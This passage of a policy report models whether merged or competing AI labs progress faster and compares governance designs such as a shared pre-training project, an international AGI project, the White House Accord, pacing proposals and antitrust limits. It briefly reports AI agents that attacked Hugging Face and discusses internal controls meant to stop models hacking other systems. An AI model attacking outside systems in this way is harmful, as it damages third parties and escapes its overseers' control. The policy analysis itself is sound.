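At e = 0.5, three labs match one lab if each gets new findings from each rival worth 37% of its own. At e = 0.8, those findings must be worth 70% of its own, so even if each lab received everything its rivals found, less than 30% of it could overlap with what the lab already had. Whether three labs can match one therefore depends mostly on the return to compute.

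At e = 0.5, the leaky labs and the single lab are close enough in speed that small changes can reverse which is faster. For example, setting s to 0.67, which fits a four-month delay for methods that last a year, lowers the leaky labs' speed from 1.04 to 0.96.

### Where the extra speed comes from

With e = 0.5, three labs that shared everything and never overlapped would reach 1.73 with no more compute than the single lab. This is because the formula assumes that researchers in the same lab get in one another's way, while those in different labs do so only when their work overlaps.

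That assumption may count some duplication twice. The stepping-on-toes effect already lowers the exponent on research effort in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so a low e may include some of what o is meant to measure. If crowding affects the whole field equally, three labs that share everything immediately should be exactly as fast as one, and the formula gives that result only if o is 0.63. With that overlap, three labs that receive 80% of each other's findings are 0.92 times as fast as one lab, and more sharing can't make them faster than one lab.

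A single lab could also organise itself as three teams. If the teams had an overlap of 0.5 and shared all their findings, the lab's speed would be 1.15, faster than the leaky labs. Its speed stays at 1 only if its managers can't keep the teams different.

The formula also treats overlap as a common core of findings that every lab makes. If overlaps instead occur at random, a lab's two rivals will sometimes send it the same finding. Allowing for this lowers the leaky labs' figure from 1.04 to 0.95. The error grows with the number of labs, so the formula is safe only for a handful. For a hundred leaky labs, it gives the absurd result that they are four times as fast as one lab.

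These changes to the structure matter about as much as plausible changes to the inputs. Similarly, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

### Five years of sharing

Labs that learn each other's methods may become more alike. If s stays at 0.8 while overlap rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 over five years, the three labs' speed falls from 1.22 to 0.85 and averages 1.04. They are faster than the single lab for the first three years, then slower. Their accumulated lead peaks after three years at about four months of progress, so a government that reviewed the arrangement then would see it at its best. The lead shrinks to a little over two months by the end of year five. If overlap then stays at 0.7, the single lab overtakes them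 sixteen months later.

A single lab can also become resistant to new approaches. If its speed also fell at a steady rate to 0.85, the three labs would be faster until the end of the five years, when the speeds would be equal.

Overlap could also rise without sharing, because researchers increasingly use AI to generate ideas. Scientific American describes two groups that used the same AI model in different ways, one in conversation and one through a system that had models propose and criticise solutions. They submitted overlapping papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, before either paper was public. This is only one case, but it shows how two teams using the same model can reach the same result.

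Automation might also strengthen the case for several labs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. A single lab that relied on copies of one model would then get less from extra compute, which would lower e. Three labs, each with its own model, might keep more variety if the models really differ. But Trammell notes that AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without any training, which would help a large lab coordinate its work. AI researchers are also unlikely to leave and start a competitor, so s might fall.

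The formula exaggerates long-run gaps because it keeps the difference in speed constant. It puts secretive labs with a speed of 0.69 18 months behind the single lab after five years. But ideas get harder to find as research advances, which would limit this gap, just as it limits a merged lab's head start. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then at e = 0.5 about eight months of growth makes up for the slower speed, so the secretive labs would never be more than about eight months behind. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* similarly derives that growth in the length of tasks AI can do is proportional to the growth of compute. A merger gives one lab more compute once, but doesn't by itself make total compute grow faster.

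### The lead over a foreign rival

Now suppose a foreign rival copies everything the domestic labs discover, after a fixed lag. Their lead is then their speed multiplied by the lag, measured in months of progress by a single lab without strict security. The table uses e = 0.5 and assumes that strict security lengthens the lag from 3 months to 12 but slows a single lab from a speed of 1 to 0.8.

| Arrangement | Speed | Lag in months | Lead in months of progress |
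|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaky labs | 1.04 | 3 | 3.1 |
| One lab without strict security | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Three secretive labs with strict security | 0.55 | 12 | 6.7 |
| One closed lab with strict security | 0.80 | 12 | 9.6 |

The closed lab is slower than the leaky labs but has three times their lead. Most of that advantage comes from security, since three equally secure labs would have more than twice the leaky labs' lead. Merging those labs into one adds the remaining 2.9 months, provided the closed lab still lets its teams share their findings.

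After two years, the closed lab has made 19.2 months of progress and its foreign rival has made 9.6. The leaky labs have made 24.9 months of progress and their rival has made 21.8. The closed lab has the larger lead, 9.6 months compared with 3.1, because it slows its rival much more.

A real rival also does its own research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, the rival would close the gap at between a third and two thirds of the leader's pace. Suppose the rival starts level with the closed lab and makes 0.6 months of progress per month by itself. After two years it has made 14.4 months of progress, so the closed lab leads by only 4.8 months. If the rival's rate is above about 0.67, the closed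 lab's lead at that point is smaller than the leaky labs' lead would be.

The lag may also shrink over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Strict security can slow the spread of knowledge, but it doesn't stop the rival's chips from improving. A Chinese merger in response to an American one, which Forethought considers possible, would also speed up the rival.

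A lab can improve its security without adopting the strictest measures. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two of RAND's five security levels place minimal burden on operations. If such measures slowed the leaky labs by 2% and lengthened the lag from three months to four, the lead would grow from 3.1 to 4.1 months. Labs that have not taken these measures could extend their lead more by adopting them than by merging without better security.

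### Which inputs have evidence behind them

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to compute, e | 0.5 | A common modelling assumption |
| Share received, s | 0.2 or 0.8 | Guesses, informed by delays between labs |
| Overlap, o | 0.3 to 0.7 | Guesses, since experiment logs are private |
| Management, q | 1 | A neutral starting point |
| Lag without strict security | 3 months | The low end of measured lags for open-weight models |
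| Lag with strict security | 12 months | A guess |
| Speed under strict security | 0.8 | A guess |

The return to compute matters most, but there is little evidence for its value. Gan also assumes 0.5. Past progress can't easily settle the value because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, we can infer only a ratio from growth rates, which is the return to research effort divided by a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort and efficiency both triple each year, the ratio is 1. A return of 0.8 fits that record as well as 0.5 does, provided ideas get harder to find at a faster rate.

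The record also comes from years when compute was growing very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains attributed to better methods may have come from more compute, which would make the returns to research look too high. The conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates over whether compute can replace researchers is less important here, because a full merger brings compute and researchers together in the same proportions.

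Better evidence would be fairly inexpensive to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking lab managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and twice the compute. An answer of 1.4 times as much would imply an e of 0.5, and 1.7 times would imply nearly 0.8, though managers might guess badly. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much more they achieve. Researchers could also get evidence about s and o by dividing the agents into three groups and letting only some findings pass between them.

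There are many historical examples of overlap, but they don't give us a rate. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a 1922 list of nearly 150 cases in which people made the same discovery independently, but the list doesn't show what share of all discoveries these were.

The evidence on management is also indirect. Mertens and colleagues find that the developer accounts for 14–34% of the differences in test scores between models, depending on the sample. Factors specific to each model account for 32–47%. The developer's share includes the effects of secret methods and data as well as good management, so it can't be converted into a value for q.

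### How to vary the calculation

It makes sense to start with e, trying 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, because the other inputs don't matter much, at any reasonable values, until e is roughly settled. The value should be high for someone who thinks the important ideas show up only in huge experiments, and low for someone who thinks large labs waste most of their extra resources.

Sharing and overlap affect speed only through s(1 − o), so they should be varied together. At e = 0.5, raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.35 to the three labs' speed if overlap is 0.5, but only 0.21 if overlap is 0.7. The share of the result that each input explains can therefore depend on which one changes first. Gan found the same problem in the model of racing labs. Removing the contest for the prize closed over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when it was done first, but 65% when averaged over both orders.

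The effect of management is simpler to calculate because q multiplies everything. If bureaucracy slows the single lab by 20%, q is 1.25 and the secretive labs rise from 0.69 to 0.87. They match the single lab only if bureaucracy slows it by 31%.

Unequal lab sizes change the results little. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 39% of the three labs' combined compute, Google DeepMind about 35% and Anthropic about 26%. Using those shares instead of equal thirds raises the leading lab's speed from 1.04 to 1.06 in the leaky case and from 0.69 to 0.73 in the secretive one.

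### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that labs do as much research when rivals can copy it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of two firms, raising the share that leaks from 0.2 to 0.8 makes each firm do a third less research. If the same happened to the three AI labs, the speed of leaky labs would fall from 1.04 to 0.69, the same as that of secretive ones. The exact match is a coincidence, but weaker incentives could cancel the whole benefit of leakage. The race to be first could equally make labs do more research than the formula assumes.

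The comparison also keeps total investment fixed. If a merged lab attracted 13% less compute, its speed at e = 0.5 would be 0.93, and the leaky labs' advantage would be clear instead of narrow. But the merged lab would have to lose about half its compute to be as slow as the secretive labs.

The formula doesn't include catastrophe risk. Three secretive labs may advance slowly and still cut corners on safety, and a closed lab with a 9.6-month lead may keep going at full speed. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could use the first table to find the slowest arrangements, but would still need a separate estimate of how careful the labs would be.

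## Arrangements between a single lab and open rivalry

Labs could share one training run and compete to sell the results, or they could stay fully separate and accept a common limit on how fast they develop AI. Such arrangements are meant to provide the savings or the safety of a single lab without giving one organisation control of the most capable AI.

### One project for pre-training

One design would have a single project do all the pre-training and let more than five companies build on its models. The project would also test for catastrophic risks, and would do only the post-training that this work requires, including training AI agents to help with its research. It could not sell anything, so it would have no profits to spend on lobbying. The companies would adapt the models, sell access and test each product for its intended use. Competition would prevent them from charging monopoly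 prices.

The savings would be smaller than in a full merger. In the earlier example, three labs with 300 units of research compute between them all repeat half of their experiments. If half of those experiments concern pre-training, and final runs count as pre-training, sharing would free 20 units from final runs and 45 from repeated experiments. That is about 22% of research compute, compared with 37% for a full merger, which would also free the 45 units spent on other repeated experiments. The companies would still duplicate one another's post-training, and they could still race at it. That race could matter a lot, because reasoning models came out of post-training.

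The risk of a leak depends on how many organisations hold the weights. If the project gives copies to six companies, seven organisations hold them, including the project. With the 10% yearly chance of theft used earlier, the chance that at least one of the seven has the weights stolen in a given year is 52%, compared with 10% if only the project has them. The project could instead keep the weights on its own servers and let companies adapt them through a controlled connection, but it could then watch every company's work and cut off any company's access.

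The power this design gives the project's leaders is a harder problem. The project's research agents might be more capable than anything the companies sell, and a ban on selling them doesn't stop the leaders from using them for other purposes. The design works only if someone outside the project can see what the agents are doing and has the authority to stop it.

### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make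 China more likely to join later.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and investors that buy in | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it agrees to stop training frontier models. In return it gets cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and a promise that the project won't use AI against its sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade. Members also ban frontier training outside the project.

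Votes follow equity, but only countries can vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition may be the only real check on American control. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 out of every 77 votes, just over two thirds.

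The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, so the plan doesn't settle how many teams there would be. It would pay for training runs three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. If effective compute grows fortyfold a year, as in the earlier example, a threefold increase equals about three and a half months of progress and a tenfold increase about seven and a half. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI forward, because he thinks the ability to stop and start matters more than the lost time. But a lead of a few months allows only a short stop, so the plan would depend mainly on the trade penalties to persuade China and others to stop training as well.

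To keep the United States from taking over, half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Six of these countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This encryption protects a stored file better than a model in use, since chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Including more countries also means vetting more people, which MacAskill concedes could make security harder than in an American project.

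MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible plan, and his main worries about it are bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Its feasibility is also doubtful. The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by taking part, and the other founders could press it to do so by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. But such threats would be believable mainly if governments expected AI to improve explosively, and MacAskill thinks American leaders probably won't expect this.

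### Open global investment

Another way to share control of AGI is to sell shares in the companies developing it. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which one or more private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

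In the version with one company, governments help it get far ahead with subsidies and restrictions on its competitors. It may buy those competitors, and the American government may agree not to enforce antitrust law against the purchases. Bostrom drops these provisions in the version with several companies, which is close to the present arrangement. He takes no side between the two. His argument for one company is that a company with competitors has less power to hold back a harmful product, because another may sell it instead. His argument for several is that competition lowers profits, which leaves more of the benefit with customers.

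Selling shares abroad gives foreign investors a share of the profits and votes, but methods, chips and staff stay where they are, so it should have little direct effect on speed or leakage. Bostrom hopes that foreign powers with a stake in the leading company would be less willing to race against it. That is plausible at the margin, but a government that fears losing a war is unlikely to stop racing in exchange for dividends. Shareholders also bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, wherever they live.

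The model is fairer than it might seem. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini index of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 96% of the world's people would have none.

### Helping the leader, or building a careful competitor

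OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a plan for competing at first and combining efforts later. If a safety-minded project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The timing is attractive because labs would stay separate while nobody knows which methods will work, and pool their efforts near the end, when a close race is most dangerous. But a lab also has the most to lose by giving up then, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough. As far as is publicly known, it has never invoked the clause. With three labs almost level in late 2026, it can reasonably say that no single project is the obvious one to help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have talked for weeks about safety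 and a joint standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, but they are still competing.

A government could also build a public lab that puts safety first and leave the private ones in place. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much that lab's restraint alone would lower the risk. If one of three labs puts only 5% of its compute into capability research, the other two cut their share from 50% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. The chance would fall to 40% if all three kept to 5%.

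A public lab's safety research and expertise may be more useful than its restraint. It could share its research with everyone, and it would employ people who know how to train frontier models but don't work for the companies that regulators have to inspect. To keep that knowledge current, though, the lab would need enough compute to stay near the frontier, and a government that had paid for such a lab might ask it to develop weapons.

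### The White House Accord

The other approach leaves the labs as they are and puts rules over them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so it covers all five of the American labs with the most compute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of controls:

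- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and sets no technical standards for the auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

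The text doesn't address how fast labs may go. Gan therefore predicts that it will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change this incentive. The audits could still make AI safer at a given speed by catching faulty controls, but Gan's model doesn't measure how well they do so.

The prediction will be hard to test. Before the Accord, OpenAI had already slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run for its own reasons. A fair test would compare signatories with similar labs that didn't sign, but the United States has no such labs.

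### The calls to pace development

Two months before the Accord, employees of the leading labs called for something stronger in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing frontier AI, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as no lab being able to risk slowing down alone.

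The government already had some power over releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But delaying a release doesn't stop a lab from using the model for its own research.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He favored slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

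1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

In late November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while again rejecting a pause. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two provisions on the speed of development. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could also block a model above certain capability levels if safety had not improved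 to match. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on compute but proposes no values for them.

The waiting period might do less than its length suggests. Three waits during a takeoff would add at most six to nine months, and probably less, because research could continue with older models. In Gan's model, even the best rule that adds at most 12 months of delay leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. If each lab's wait starts when it finishes its model, a lab that finishes a month before its rivals would also finish waiting a month before them, so it would have as much reason to hurry as before.

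Thresholds could change that incentive, depending on how the agency lifts them. If it lets every lab past a threshold on the same day, arriving early brings no advantage. If it lets each lab past once that lab shows its model is safe, labs will compete to produce evidence of safety. This is an improvement if the tests are good, but poor tests would encourage labs to cheat.

Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, about the gap between the top three labs in October. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. By the reasoning in Gan's model, they will achieve little unless other labs do the same.

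### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics see a commercial motive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, because only large, rich ones can afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against citing safety when they lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

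The criticism applies more strongly to audits and embedded evaluators than to a speed limit. Audits and evaluators cost a small lab about as much as a large one, which favours the large lab. Amodei would exempt companies below the frontier, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it was catching up. A speed limit has the opposite effect because it holds back the leaders. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed ones in early December, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the leaders' advantage. The Accord is roughly what incumbents would ask for if they wanted only to protect themselves, which is audits without a speed limit.

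The opposite complaint is that the rules are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a lab determined to get round them. He also writes that evaluators have not received the full access that labs promised, partly because labs want to protect their intellectual property. This conflict will persist, because any evaluator with full access could leak what they see.

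### Antitrust law

Labs that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A lab that slows down on its own faces much less legal risk, because the offence is agreeing with competitors to do so.

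In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that such an agreement already existed. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company wouldn't wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of one. It is also uncertain how much a slowdown would hurt subscribers. Gan notes that labs doing less research would have more chips for serving customers, but the model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

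American antitrust law is more lenient toward competitors who do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Ventures that notify the government are also liable only for actual damages if they lose a case, rather than the usual triple damages. SEMATECH, the chip consortium, is the sort of venture the Act protects. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere, and a pacing agreement restricts members' research in this way. Rivals therefore face less legal risk when they cooperate to speed up research than when they agree to slow it down.

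Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow coordination on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports objections from lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies that it could strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane considers a waiver unnecessary for the three labs' safety talks. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute implies.

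Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can build a weapon is fairly safe legally, but agreeing on how fast to train is risky. Cooperation that falls between these two also carries some risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the regular meetings promised in the Accord could raise antitrust concerns, even though the signatories agreed only to set safety standards at them.

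Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust risk. If Congress set the pace, the labs would be following a law and wouldn't need an agreement with one another, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. A law would also bind a lab that wanted to keep racing. A merger would avoid the problem too, because the labs would no longer be separate companies that could collude, but it would eliminate far more competition than a pacing agreement and would need its own approval.

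### Signs that an arrangement is working

A pacing rule is working if all the labs reduce the share of their compute used for capability research at about the same time. If one lab's share falls while the others' hold steady, the rule is restraining only that lab. Evaluators could check the shares using records of which jobs ran on which chips. They would also have to look at what the jobs were for, because a lab could relabel capability research as safety work, and some research is both.

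The value of outside access depends on its details. Evaluators should be able to examine models that a lab uses only internally, watch training in progress and publish a bad finding without the lab's permission. It also matters who pays them and who can dismiss them. If evaluators delay nothing for a year, the labs may have been careful or the evaluators may have been powerless, so regulators might plant a known fault in a test system to see whether anyone reports it.

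Changes in the domestic labs' lead over foreign labs show how much ground they lose by holding back. If foreign labs close the gap while domestic ones slow down, the arrangement can't last much longer. Public releases would be a misleading measure of the gap, because a lab that keeps its best models to itself looks slower than it is, and its foreign competitors look closer. Evaluators with access to internal models could at least measure the domestic labs' true position.

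Someone should check regularly whether a merged project could split up again. It could if two groups inside it each had the staff, chips and know-how to train a frontier model alone, and if employees were free to leave and compete. MacAskill's treaty is temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the expiry date would be of little use if no separate teams were left by then. Bostrom's single company would be especially hard to undo, because it would have bought its competitors, and governments would have promised foreign shareholders not to interfere with it.

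### The designs compared

These are rough judgments, relative to the competing labs of late 2026.

| Design | Speed | Leakage | Safety | Ease of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training project, many companies | Some savings, but duplicated post-training | Higher if companies hold the weights | No domestic race in pre-training, possibly one in post-training | Moderate, since only one pre-training team remains |
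| MacAskill's international project | Larger training runs, perhaps more bureaucracy | Fewer organisations but more countries to vet | Room to pause, especially if outsiders also stop | Hard, despite the temporary treaty |
| Open global investment, one company | State support, but less variety | Like any single lab | No domestic race, but owners ignore most outside harm | Very hard |
| Open global investment, several companies | Little change | Little change | Little change, perhaps less foreign rivalry | Easy |
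| Charter-style promise to help the leader | Little change until the labs combine | Rises when the labs combine | One competitor fewer at the end, if the lab keeps its promise | Hard once the teams have joined |
| Careful public lab beside private ones | Slightly slower if it replaces a racing lab | One more target if it is an additional lab | Modest gain, more if it shares safety research | Easy |
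| White House Accord | No slowdown expected | Slightly more outsiders with access | Better controls, same incentive to race | Easy |
| Binding speed limit on every domestic lab | Slower | Slightly more outsiders with access | Large gain in Gan's model, less if foreign labs keep racing | Easy |
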